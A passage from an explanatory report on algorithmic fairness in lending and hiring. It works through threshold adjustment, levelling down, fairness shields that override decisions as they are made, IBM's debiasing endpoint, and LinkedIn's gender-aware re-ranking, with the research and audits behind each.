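| True positive rate | 83% | 62.5% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 8.3% | 19% |
| Share of approved people who repay | 91% | 83% | 75% |

The impact ratio rises from 0.55 to 0.81. The 33 additional people in group B who get a loan and repay it benefit most clearly. Another 25 get a loan and default, which may leave them worse off than a refusal would have. Nobody in group A loses a loan, as long as the lender has enough money to make 58 more loans.

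The lender bears most of the cost. If a default costs six times what a good loan earns, the 25 extra defaults cost as much as 150 good loans earn, and only 33 extra good loans offset them. The lender's profit would fall from the earnings of 100 good loans to a loss equal to the earnings of 17. To avoid that loss, it would have to charge borrowers more, accept a smaller improvement for group B, or find data that better identify who in group B will repay.

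Hardt and colleagues consider that pressure an advantage. Under a single cut-off, the model's mistakes hurt creditworthy people in a poorly predicted group, who cannot improve the model. Equal opportunity shifts the loss to the lender, which can invest in better prediction. The argument is weaker if the lender can pass the cost on to its customers or stop lending in places where many people belong to group B.

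Equalized odds is harder to reach. In the example, the false positive rates do not match under either cut-off. Lowering a group's cut-off raises both its true and false positive rates, and the ROC curve plots one against the other. If the model ranks group A's applicants more accurately, A's curve is higher than B's, and there may be no pair of cut-offs that gives both groups the same two rates. The lender then has to make its decisions about group A less accurate, for example by approving at random some applicants who score between two cut-offs.

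Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under each rule, compared with the most profitable set of cut-offs. They assumed that a lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
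| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under equal opportunity, the lender gave up 7% of the profit, much less than in the loan example. One reason is that this lender could also raise the cut-offs for groups with high approval rates. Equalized odds cost more because the lender had to be as inaccurate for every group as it was for the one it predicted worst. It also lent more cautiously, so people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan. The percentages illustrate the method and do not come from a real lender's accounts. The researchers counted a default on any of a person's debts, which is far more common than a default on a new loan.

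### Do complex methods beat simple thresholds?

Many researchers assumed that a model trained to be fair would be more accurate than one adjusted afterwards. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still says that methods applied during training typically offer the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Agarwal and colleagues' experiments gave this view some support, since threshold adjustment sometimes made more errors than their training method at a similar fairness gap.

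Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that such comparisons had been uneven. Researchers usually required threshold adjustment to close the gap completely but allowed other methods to leave a small one. They also built the competing methods on different underlying models, so a method could look better because its underlying model was more accurate. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of threshold adjustment that can stop at any chosen gap. They also "unprocessed" the constrained models by choosing the group cut-offs that made them most accurate, regardless of fairness, which showed how good the underlying scores were.

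The researchers trained 11,000 models, 1,000 in each of 11 scenarios. Most scenarios used US census records, with tasks such as predicting income or employment and data sets of up to 2.3 million people. Each set contained 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 random settings of each. In every scenario, the researchers took the model with the most accurate underlying scores and varied only its group thresholds. At every size of gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. The reductions method also took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary version of the same model.

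On three of the five main census tasks, the best underlying model came from a fairness method instead of ordinary training. It did better because its scores were more accurate, not because it closed the gap in a better way. Cruz and Hardt tested only error-rate gaps on tabular data, where standard algorithms probably predict almost as well as possible. In theory, threshold adjustment can do worse when the scores are further from the best possible prediction, as they may be for images or text.

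Later benchmarks offer little support for returning to constrained training. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic records designed to protect privacy. Constrained training preserved accuracy but narrowed gaps less than correcting the data or the outputs did. The reductions method was the only training-time method that helped consistently. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models under a constraint and then adjusted their outputs. The combination usually performed between the two methods used alone.

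The sensible starting point for a lender with tabular data is therefore to build the most accurate model it can and then adjust the thresholds. The main reason to prefer constrained training is that separate thresholds require the lender to use the applicant's group when making a decision, which in the United States exposes it to a claim of disparate treatment.

### What a constraint costs in accuracy

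Closing a gap can cost almost nothing when an organisation has a fixed number of places to give out. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four such cases:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
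- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in San Salvador, El Salvador
- help for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of going unfunded on the website DonorsChoose

For each group, the researchers measured the true positive rate, which is the share of people in need whom the program would reach. They chose a threshold for each group using one period's data and tested the thresholds on a later period, as an agency would have to do. Before this adjustment, the models in Johnson County reached a share of white people in need that was 40–100% higher than the share of Black people in need. The adjustment brought the ratio close to one. In all four settings, the share of selected cases that needed help changed by no more than one percentage point.

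Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy is small because resources are scarce. When a program can help only a few people, those just below the cut-off are about as likely to need help as those just above it, so swapping some for others lowers accuracy only slightly. They expect larger losses where resources are less scarce, or where the model predicts much less well for one group. Swapping can also harm people, because each place given to a person in need from one group may be taken from a person in need in another.

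In the loan example, the lower cut-off for group B prevents 33 wrongful refusals and adds 25 defaults, which reduces the lender's total errors from 170 to 162. Accuracy rises from 83.0% to 83.8%, but the lender's profit disappears. Studies that count every error equally, such as Cruz and Hardt's, are therefore little help in estimating what a lender would pay.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight bias-reduction methods, including reweighing, adversarial debiasing and threshold adjustment, to 44 prediction tasks built from five data sets. Among tasks with a single protected characteristic, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose by a large amount in 38–84%, depending on the method, and the advantaged group's rate fell by a large amount in 31–63%. The methods that narrowed the gap between groups most also tended to lower the advantaged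 group's rate most.

### Why a constraint can fail on new applicants

Limiting the gap in true positive rates between groups in the training data does not guarantee that the gap will stay within that limit for new applicants. A flexible model can memorise its training examples and correctly approve every creditworthy person among them. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 100%, which satisfies the constraint however differently the model treats new people. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) tested several constrained training methods on the COMPAS data. All of them produced larger gaps on new cases than in training, particularly when they had few training examples.

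Even a simple cut-off depends on chance, because the lender sets group B's using only a sample of 160 people who would repay. At a true positive rate of 83%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about six percentage points. With only 16 such people, it would be about 18 points. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee weakens in the same way, so a group with a quarter as many examples can have roughly twice the error in its constraint.

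Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found signs of both problems. Narla applied the threshold adjustment in Fairlearn, a widely used open-source toolkit, to data on lending, criminal justice, health, education and other areas. When groups' rates of positive predictions initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, the adjustment reduced the gap for 9 of 14 combinations of model and data set. The other five also improved when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. When the rates initially differed by less than five points, the adjustment widened the gap in 3 of 4 combinations.

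Four cases are too few to establish a rule about small gaps, but the result is plausible. A gap near zero has little room to shrink, so random error in the new thresholds will often widen it. A lender should set its thresholds on files it kept out of training, then measure the gap again on a third set. These steps will not protect the lender if its applicants change, as the patients did when X-ray models moved to new hospitals.

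### Combinations of groups

A constraint covers only the groups the lender names. Suppose the lender has equalised true positive rates between groups A and B, and between men and women. The table shows only creditworthy applicants.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 141 of 180 approved (78%) | 159 of 180 (88%) | 300 of 360 (83%) |
| Group B | 76 of 80 (95%) | 57 of 80 (71%) | 133 of 160 (83%) |
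| Total | 217 of 260 (83%) | 216 of 260 (83%) | 433 of 520 (83%) |

Both comparisons look fair, yet the lender refuses 29% of creditworthy women in group B and only 5% of creditworthy men in the same group. The lender can fix this by treating the four combinations of sex and group as separate groups in the constraint. Agarwal and colleagues did this with sex and race in one experiment, and their method could handle the lender's four groups.

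Combining attributes soon makes the groups very small. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so the 160 creditworthy people in group B would be spread thinly over many of them. Rodolfa and colleagues saw the effect of group size in Johnson County, where Hispanic people made up about 11% of each cohort. The adjustment narrowed the gap for them on average, but their results varied much more from period to period than those for Black people. A more elaborate approach, which chose the best model separately for each group, did worse for Hispanic people until the researchers raised their share above 20% by resampling.

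Comparing more groups also tends to produce larger gaps. In Cruz and Hardt's income data, the most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap of 38 percentage points across four racial groups and 16 points across only the two largest. A lender has to choose which combinations it has enough data to constrain, but it can at least monitor the others. The combinations it leaves out because they are small will often include the people for whom the model works worst.

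### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many fairness methods close gaps by *levelling down*, making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. They imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more borderline Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can still close it by marking some white patients as low risk. This leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patients.

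The loan example allows the same move. The table compares several ways of changing how many creditworthy people the lender approves.

| | Group A, of 360 | Group B, of 160 | True positive rates, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present cut-offs | 300 | 100 | 83% / 62.5% |
| Levelling down | 225 | 100 | 62.5% / 62.5% |
| Meeting in between | 270 | 120 | 75% / 75% |
| Levelling up | 300 | 133 | 83% / 83% |
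| Minimum of 75% for each group | 300 | 120 | 83% / 75% |

Levelling down means refusing an additional 75 creditworthy people in group A without helping anyone in group B. A report that gave only the size of the gap would not show this, because the gap is also zero after levelling up or meeting in between.

Software tends towards the middle option because it is usually set to equalise two rates while keeping accuracy as high as possible, with no requirement for how high the rates should be. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy least, so the most accurate solution usually approves some borderline people in the disadvantaged group and refuses some in the advantaged one. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern for men and women when they ran Fairlearn's own introductory income-prediction example. They also cite research on computer vision in which most fairness methods reduced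 the detection rate for every group.

In tabular data, however, Chen and colleagues found that disadvantaged groups usually did gain. Their results look more like a transfer from one group to another than pure levelling down. But a transfer can still include avoidable losses. Meeting in between and setting a 75% minimum give creditworthy people in group B the same result, but the minimum spares 30 creditworthy people in group A from rejection.

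Strict egalitarians defend levelling down because they value equality for its own sake, even if nobody benefits. Others argue that a temporary loss for everyone can force a change. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to any couple until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could likewise refuse to release a model that works well only for the majority. This second defence requires a deliberate goal and a plausible way to reach it, which a lender lacks if its software simply refuses 75 more good borrowers.

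Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with a minimum rate for each group. In their tests on the income data, raising the minimum increased women's rate of favourable predictions until it matched men's, without lowering men's. This reduced accuracy more than the usual method did, because it required changing predictions made with higher confidence. A lower minimum gave women the same rate as the usual method did, again without reducing men's.

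*OxonFair* (2024) describes a toolkit that can enforce such minimums, for example by requiring a skin-disease classifier to detect at least 70% of cases in every group. It warns that the software may still lower a group's rate towards the minimum if that improves accuracy, so the toolkit has a separate setting to prevent levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group. If the lender used the present rates as baselines, it could no longer reach equality by lowering group A's rate.

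Someone still has to choose what the minimum applies to and how high it should be. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that levelling up leaves the first choice open and notes an alternative, *maximin*, which selects the model under which the worst-off group does best. The lender has the same reasons as before to apply the minimum to the true positive rate. It could start with a minimum it can afford and raise it as its predictions for group B improve.

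Setting a minimum also does not increase the resources available. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses caused by a fairness method from losses that a fixed budget makes unavoidable. If the lender could fund only 450 loans, each extra approval in group B would displace one in group A. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) applies a similar test to a program that identifies students who may need help. Advisers could handle only 8–25% of students, so the study treats a correction that flags many more as impractical, even if it narrows the measured gap.

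## Algorithms that correct decisions as they are made

The thresholds a lender sets before launch control only the average gap in approval rates between groups, and only if new applicants resemble those in its past records. The gap in any one month may be much larger. A program that counts decisions as the lender makes them can keep the gap within a limit, but two people with identical applications may then get different decisions because they applied on different days.

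### How a fair rule produces an unfair month

Suppose exactly half of all potential applicants in each group meet the lender's threshold, so demographic parity holds on average. If 50 people from each group apply in a month, chance alone will put the two approval rates more than 15 percentage points apart in about 13% of months. With 500 from each group, that would happen about twice in a million months. The problem therefore mainly affects small branches, small groups and short reporting periods.

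A fixed correction also goes out of date when applicants change. In the loan example, a lower threshold for group B raised its approval rate to 44.5% and the impact ratio to 0.81. Suppose a large employer closes, and the share of group B's applicants who would repay falls from 40% to 30%. If the threshold still approves the same share of those who would repay and the same share of those who wouldn't, it approves about 38% of the group, and the ratio falls to 0.69. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues add that approval rates can also shift because the lender retrains its model on new data, or because its past decisions change the population it serves.

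### Inside a fairness shield

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a program, called a shield, designed to keep the gap within a limit in every run, however short. The lender chooses a horizon, such as the next 20 applicants, and a limit on the gap at the end of it. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for overriding that recommendation, but nothing about income or credit history. For demographic parity, it counts the applicants and approvals in each of the two groups.

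The software calculates the cheapest policy before the first applicant arrives, working backwards from the end. Write n for the four counts and v(n) for the lowest expected cost of the overrides still to come. After the last decision,

v(n) = 0 if the gap is within the limit, and ∞ if it is not

The infinite cost rules out every policy that could finish outside the limit. At each earlier point,

v(n) = Σ θ(x) × min{ v(n after following the model), c + v(n after overriding it) }

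The sum runs over every possible next case x, a combination of group, recommendation and override cost c. θ(x) is the probability of that case. When an applicant arrives, the shield compares the two terms in the brackets and chooses the option with the smaller term.

Suppose the limit is 0.15 and one applicant remains. The lender has approved 5 of 10 people from group A and 3 of 9 from group B.

| Last applicant | Decision | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Gap |
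|---|---|---|---|---|
| From B | Approve | 5/10 = 50% | 4/10 = 40% | 10 points |
| From B | Refuse | 5/10 = 50% | 3/10 = 30% | 20 points |
| From A | Approve | 6/11 = 55% | 3/9 = 33% | 21 points |
| From A | Refuse | 5/11 = 45% | 3/9 = 33% | 12 points |

The shield must approve anyone from group B and refuse anyone from group A, whatever their merits. Suppose 60% of applicants come from A, the model recommends approving 55% of applicants from A and 30% of those from B, and each override carries a penalty of 1. The shield then overrides the model with probability 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.7, so v(n) is 0.61.

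The decision before that one shows why the backward calculation matters. With two applicants left, the lender has approved 5 of 10 from A and 3 of 8 from B, and the model recommends refusing the next person, who is from B. Following the model leads to the position in the table, with an expected cost of 0.61. Overriding it costs 1 now but brings group B to 4 of 9, after which any final decision satisfies the limit. Because 0.61 is less than 1, the shield follows the model and leaves any correction to the final decision. If the current applicant were a borderline case with an override cost of 0.5, the shield would approve them.

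The calculation is fast because it depends only on the counts, not their order. A run of 100 applicants has more than 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of groups and decisions, but only about 4.6 million possible sets of counts. Building the shield took about one second. The guarantee holds even if the lender estimates θ badly, because the shield counts the actual groups and decisions. A poor estimate only makes the overrides more expensive than necessary.

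A lender can always satisfy the limit by approving everyone or refusing everyone. But the shield has to allow for even the most lopsided sequence of applicants. If the first 19 of 20 applicants all came from group A and the last from group B, group B's rate would be either 0% or 100%. To stay within the limit, the lender would need to have approved at most 2 or at least 17 of the 19. *Towards Responsible AI* acknowledges that planning for such unlikely sequences can make a shield too conservative.

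### What the guarantee cost in simulation

Cano and colleagues tested shields on four public data sets. For each, they trained an ordinary model and four models that used different fairness methods, then simulated 30 runs at each of several limits between 0.05 and 0.2. Each run had 100 people for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. The models never broke the limit with a shield, but without one they broke it in 44% of cases for demographic parity (42% according to the paper's appendix) and 65% for equal opportunity.

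The shielded result follows from the design, so the loss of accuracy under the shields is more informative. The table shows the average losses for the ordinary models at a limit of 0.1, as percentages of each model's original accuracy. The last two columns compare the accuracy that remains under the equal-opportunity shield with that of a system that always answers "no".

| Data and protected characteristic | Original accuracy | Loss, demographic parity | Loss, equal opportunity | Accuracy left, equal opportunity | Always "no" |
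|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 85% | 1.9% | 11.7% | 75% | 75% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 91% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 89% | 89% |
| COMPAS, race | 65% | 1.0% | 18.9% | 53% | 54% |
| German Credit, sex | 76% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 34% | 30% |
| German Credit, age | 75% | 3.5% | 58.7% | 31% | 30% |

Enforcing demographic parity usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Outside the Bank Marketing data, no model lost more than about 3.5% of its accuracy. The loss was higher in that data set, probably because a single decision can change the smaller age group's approval rate by a third or a half. That group makes up only 2.6% of people, or two or three in a run of 100.

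Enforcing equal opportunity sometimes caused very large losses. The last two columns are so close that the shield was probably refusing nearly everyone, although this is inferred from accuracy, not from a count of refusals. The likely reason is that an approval affects the true positive rate only if the applicant qualifies, which the shield does not know when it decides. Each decision must therefore leave the shield able to meet the limit whether or not the applicant qualifies. Refusing everyone does this because both groups then have a true positive rate of zero, which is an extreme form of levelling down. Relaxing the limit to 0.2 reduced the loss for age in the German data, but only to 36%.

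The override costs also affect whose decisions the shield changes. Every override had the same cost in these simulations, but a lender might prefer to use lost profit. In the loan example, refusing a person from group A whom the model would approve loses, on average, 0.36 times the profit on a good loan. Approving a person from group B whom the model would refuse loses 4.5 times the profit on a good loan. A shield with those costs would close the gap mostly by refusing people from group A, 91% of whom would have repaid, and few people from group B would gain. The lender could discourage this by setting a higher cost for overriding an approval. *Towards Responsible AI* instead proposes using the model's confidence as the cost, which directs overrides towards borderline cases.

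### Repeating the check every quarter

A lender that reports every quarter needs the limit to hold for all decisions so far at the end of each quarter. Cano and colleagues propose three versions of the shield for this purpose, and each needs some assumption about how many people from each group will apply.

The *Static-Fair* version resets its counts every quarter and reuses the same policy. Each quarter then satisfies the limit, but the whole year may not. Suppose the lender approves 30% of both groups in one quarter, when 20 people from A and 80 from B apply. In the next quarter, it approves 60% of both, when 80 people from A and 20 from B apply. The gap in approval rates is zero in each quarter, yet over the half-year the lender has approved 54% of group A and 36% of group B. The running total is guaranteed to satisfy the limit only if the groups are equal in size every quarter.

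The *Static-BW* version avoids this by keeping each group's approval rate inside a fixed band, such as 40% to 55%. Rates that stay in the band every quarter also stay in it over the year, so the gap between groups cannot exceed 15 points. With a band that wide, the shield needs at least seven applicants from each group per quarter, because with fewer it may be impossible to land inside the band. If only three people from a group apply, for example, the group's rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

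The *Dynamic* version carries the totals forward and recalculates its policy at the start of each quarter. Its guarantee holds if

1/N_A + 1/N_B ≤ limit + gap so far

where N_A and N_B are the total numbers of applicants from each group by the end of the coming quarter. With a limit of 0.15 and no gap so far, 14 people from each group are enough.

Cano and colleagues simulated 20 runs of ten periods, with 50 applicants in each period. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for demographic parity and the second for equal opportunity.

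| Version | Assumption held | Limit met |
|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 0% / 0% | 95.7% / 100% |
| Static-BW | 43.8% / 4.1% | 83.1% / 56.4% |
| Dynamic | 100% / 49.8% | 100% / 100% |

The Dynamic shield also preserved the most accuracy under demographic parity, losing at most 2.1% at a limit of 0.1. Under equal opportunity it lost between 2% and 14%, while Static-Fair lost up to 62%. But once its assumption can no longer be met, the Dynamic shield, like Static-BW, stops intervening until the next period. Protection is therefore most likely to lapse when few people from one group apply.

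### Nudging with a probability

The shields above either leave a decision alone or override it with certainty. *Energy Shields for Fairness* describes a shield that overrides decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the running average moves away from a target. The simplest example is a website that shows each visitor an advertisement from company A or company B and wants each company to get half the placements. If x is company A's share so far, the shield could use

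override probability = 3(x − 0.5)²

The algorithm replaces company A's next advertisement with one from company B 3% of the time when x = 0.6 and 27% of the time when x = 0.8. It never replaces an advertisement from company B while A is ahead, because showing B's advertisement already narrows the gap.

This curve is too gentle to correct a strong bias. If the website's system chooses company A 65% of the time, A's share settles at about 62%, because the override probability falls as the share approaches the target. To hold the share at 50%, the shield must still replace 23% of company A's advertisements when the share is at 50%. Designers can arrange this by putting the lowest point of the curve below 50%. The shield then overrides 15% of all decisions in the long run, which is the difference between the system's 65% rate and the 50% target.

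For loans, x is the difference between the approval rates of groups A and B. When A's rate is higher, the shield may override only approvals in A and refusals in B.

An energy shield can guarantee where the gap will settle in the long run, which the earlier shields cannot. In the short run, the gap is only highly likely to stay within a wider range, and only after an initial period in which the lender tolerates larger gaps. The general formula for this probability is very conservative. In the advertising case, with a range of ten points either side of the settling point, it puts the risk of being outside the range below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. The designers therefore calculate the risk for earlier decisions exactly.

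These guarantees assume that the underlying approval rates stay fixed. If the rates are fixed but unknown, the shield can estimate them as it runs. If they keep changing, no useful shield can guarantee that the average will settle at one point, but a steep enough curve can keep it within a range over the long run. This makes some progress on a problem that Cano and colleagues described in 2025 as unstudied, even for changes that follow a known pattern.

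The researchers compared the methods on 500 simulated decisions per test, using three of the same data sets. The energy shield ended with an average gap of 2.6 points after about 25 overrides per test, Static-Fair with 3.6 points after about 24, and Dynamic with 7.2 points after about six. The researchers set the older shields a limit of 15 points and gave the energy shield an additional long-run limit of 7.5, so the results don't show that energy shields are better at the same task. A lender that only needs to stay within 15 points could use Dynamic, which made about a quarter as many overrides as the energy shield.

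### Updating the rule itself

*Online learning* changes the decision rule after each round of feedback instead of overriding particular decisions. Researchers judge such an algorithm by its *regret*, which is how much worse it did than some benchmark, such as the best fixed choice in hindsight. They can add long-term constraints, such as a limit on the gap between groups. The algorithm may break a constraint in some rounds as long as the average violation shrinks towards zero. If the total violation grows with the square root of the number of decisions, for example, the average could be 0.1 after 100 decisions and 0.01 after 10,000, so the guarantee is weak for a branch with only 100 applicants.

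The usual theory also assumes that one fixed choice would satisfy every constraint in every round, which is doubtful when applicants change. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) relaxes this assumption by comparing the algorithm with a benchmark that can change over time and has to satisfy only the current round's constraints. Its guarantees are useful when conditions change slowly, but they still concern long-run performance.

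### IBM's debiasing endpoint

IBM sells a simpler form of runtime correction in its monitoring product, Watson OpenScale. The product also works with models hosted by other companies, according to IBM's *Watson OpenScale*. IBM's *Reviewing debiased transactions* explains the method. Every hour, the software takes recent cases, switches the recorded group from minority to majority or vice versa, and sends the altered cases back to the model. It uses the results to build a second model that predicts which new cases the original model will treat in a biased way.

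A lender can then send each application to a web address (an endpoint) instead of directly to its model. Suppose the model refuses an applicant from group B, the software flags the case, and the model approves the same file with the group changed to A. The endpoint returns the approval as the "debiased" answer. IBM's *Understanding how debiasing works* says the endpoint also returns the original answer, so the lender's own software determines which one takes effect. The feature is off by default in new deployments.

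The endpoint checks whether an applicant would have received a different answer if they belonged to another group. This is closer to individual fairness than a shield, which keeps the running gap within a limit. IBM says the product corrects both direct and indirect bias. But switching the group field cannot by itself change the answer of a model that never receives that field, and it leaves proxies such as an address unchanged. IBM's explanation of the method includes no results for real applicants.

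### Order of arrival and other objections

In the worked example, the last applicant from group B gets a loan because the lender had approved only three of the previous nine. If it had approved four, the model's recommendation to reject the applicant would have stood. A decision about one applicant can therefore determine whether another gets a loan, which violates individual fairness.

It is only partly convincing to defend the shield as a lottery among borderline cases on the grounds that the date of an application has nothing to do with race or merit. The shield often postpones a costly override in case later applicants make it unnecessary, so overrides are likely to bunch near the end of a period. A broker who knew the counts could tell clients when to apply. At the final step, the limit takes priority over any cost, so the person affected may not be a borderline case. Random overrides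 make the changes less sudden but leave similar people with different chances. A lender that can wait a few days could reduce the problem by deciding applications in batches and choosing the strongest candidates from each group.

A related objection is that the shield compensates the wrong people. *Towards Responsible AI* gives a hiring example with a limit of 0.2, in which an employer accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B among the first 1,000 candidates. A Dynamic shield would then allow rates of 50% and 72% in the next 1,000, because group B's earlier shortfall offsets its later advantage. The group B candidates whom the employer rejected earlier gain nothing. This offsetting makes sense if the purpose is to ensure that a group receives its share of jobs or loans over a year. To correct wrongful refusals, a lender should instead reopen its old files and offer loans to the people it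 wrongly refused.

The shield also requires each applicant's group at the time of the decision. Lenders often lack this information, and in the United States, using it to change an individual result can expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment. Accounting for combinations of groups also takes more computation. Splitting groups A and B by sex, for example, creates four groups and requires eight counts instead of four. For 100 applicants, that raises the number of possible sets of counts from 4.6 million to about 350 billion.

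Equal opportunity is also harder to enforce in lending than in the simulations, which revealed right after each decision whether the person was qualified. A real borrower may take years to repay, and the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A quarterly shield for loans could therefore enforce demographic parity, but to enforce equal opportunity it would have to rely on predicted repayments, which may have the same bias as the model.

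Neither *Fairness Shields* nor *Energy Shields for Fairness* reports a test on live decisions. Their simulations draw people from stored data sets, so applicants cannot respond to a decision, time their applications or complain about an override. The closest evidence from large-scale use concerns Meta's bid controller for housing advertisements, which adjusts who sees an advertisement, not who gets a loan. A lender could begin with a silent trial, in which the shield changes no decisions but records the overrides it would have made. The lender could then count how many of these affected clearly strong or clearly weak applicants, and how many came in the last days of the quarter.

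## Re-ranking candidates and search results by group

A fairness shield has to decide about each applicant before the next one arrives, while a search engine for recruiters scores all its candidates at once, so when they applied doesn't affect their place. But the search engine still has to rank them, and people near the top get most of the attention. LinkedIn and Pinterest have both reordered their results to give groups a fairer share of the top places. Both tested the change on their own users, but neither measured whether anyone got a job as a result.

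### Why position matters

A lender can approve two equally good applicants, but a ranked list can put only one of them first. For this reason, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that fairness measures for yes-or-no decisions transfer imperfectly to candidate search. It cites Singh and Joachims, who argued in 2018 for comparing *exposure*, the attention a candidate's position attracts.

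A common model assumes that each place gets a fixed fraction less attention than the one above it. The share that goes to place k is then

attention(k) = p × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

where p is the share that goes to first place. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, set p at 0.015 for lists of 300 people. If a page shows 25 people, the first page gets 31% of the attention and the fourth gets 10%. A search engine could therefore list equal numbers of men and women and still give men far more exposure.

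### LinkedIn's rule for filling each place

Employers use LinkedIn Recruiter to find and contact candidates. LinkedIn's matching algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), the algorithms referred more men than women simply because men often seek new jobs more aggressively. LinkedIn built a second program to counteract this imbalance.

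Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, explain the method LinkedIn used in Recruiter. The program counts the men and women who match a recruiter's search and takes their shares as its targets. If a group's share is p, the first k places must include at least pk of its members, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up. The program then fills the list from the top:

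1. If a group would fall below its minimum, the program takes that group's best-scoring remaining candidate.
2. Otherwise, it takes the best-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

Suppose 60% of the people who match a search are men and 40% are women.

| Place | Women allowed so far | By score alone | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0–1 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
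| 3 | 1–2 | Man, 0.91 | Woman, 0.89 |
| 4 | 1–2 | Man, 0.90 | Man, 0.91 |
| 5 | 2 | Woman, 0.89 | Woman, 0.86 |
| 6 | 2–3 | Man, 0.87 | Man, 0.90 |
| 7 | 2–3 | Woman, 0.86 | Man, 0.87 |
| 8 | 3–4 | Man, 0.85 | Woman, 0.83 |
| 9 | 3–4 | Man, 0.84 | Man, 0.85 |
| 10 | 4 | Woman, 0.83 | Woman, 0.80 |

At third place, the list must include at least one woman (40% of three is 1.2, rounded down), so the program picks the woman with the highest score. By tenth place, a woman with a score of 0.80 has displaced a man with 0.84.

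The rule doesn't equalise exposure. If each place gets 20% less attention than the one above, the rule raises women's share of the attention in this list from 18% to 31%, still below 40%. The minimum rounds down, so the first two places can both go to men, and women with lower scores enter as late as the rule permits.

Geyik and colleagues relate their target to equal opportunity by treating everyone who matches the search as qualified. The comparison therefore depends on how well the search identifies qualified people. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken experience and this excludes many capable women, the program will aim for the smaller share of women among the remaining candidates. The method also guarantees its minimums only for up to three groups, because with four, two groups can be due the same place in the ranking.

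### The live test and what followed

LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, a random half of whom saw re-ranked lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 places, the less well represented gender's typical share rose from about 77% of its target to 99%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and that candidates accepted stayed within 1% of their previous levels. LinkedIn then extended the method to all Recruiter users.

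The test is good evidence that re-ranking did not discourage recruiters. But Geyik and colleagues do not report how many messages went to women, so the totals may have stayed steady because recruiters ignored the new ranking and contacted the same people as before.

LinkedIn has since added measures that do not change the ranking. In August 2022 it announced "Diversity Nudges", which Thier (2022), in *Corporate America is still too male*, describes as alerts to recruiters whose talent pool is unbalanced by gender. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) separates equal treatment by the AI from the goal of an equitable product. For equal treatment, LinkedIn checks metrics such as predictive parity and looks for corrections that do not use group data. The nudges are part of its work towards an equitable product.

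An outside audit suggests that the lists are no longer as balanced as the 2018 test reported. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches for *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, and estimated gender from first names. In nearly every search for a specific position, women held a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the whole list. The gap almost disappeared by about the 75th place. When the researchers repeated searches over several days, women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 about seven percentage points more often than men.

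Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its lists by gender, but less effectively at the top. The fading gap is weak evidence of an adjustment because some searches returned fewer than 200 people, and the first 100 of so few will resemble the whole list anyway. The shortfall at the top is more informative because LinkedIn's published rule would keep women within one person of their target at every place. Either LinkedIn has changed the system or it was working from different data than the auditors. The data may have differed because the auditors used a cheaper version of Recruiter that showed only people within three connections of the account holder.

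### When the software guesses the group

LinkedIn's system relied on inferred gender, and even one wrong guess can undo the whole correction. Suppose the software labels the top-scoring man in the list of ten as a woman. He takes first place and counts towards the women's minimum. The same two steps then produce the order by score alone, with three women in fifth, seventh and tenth place, but the program would count four.

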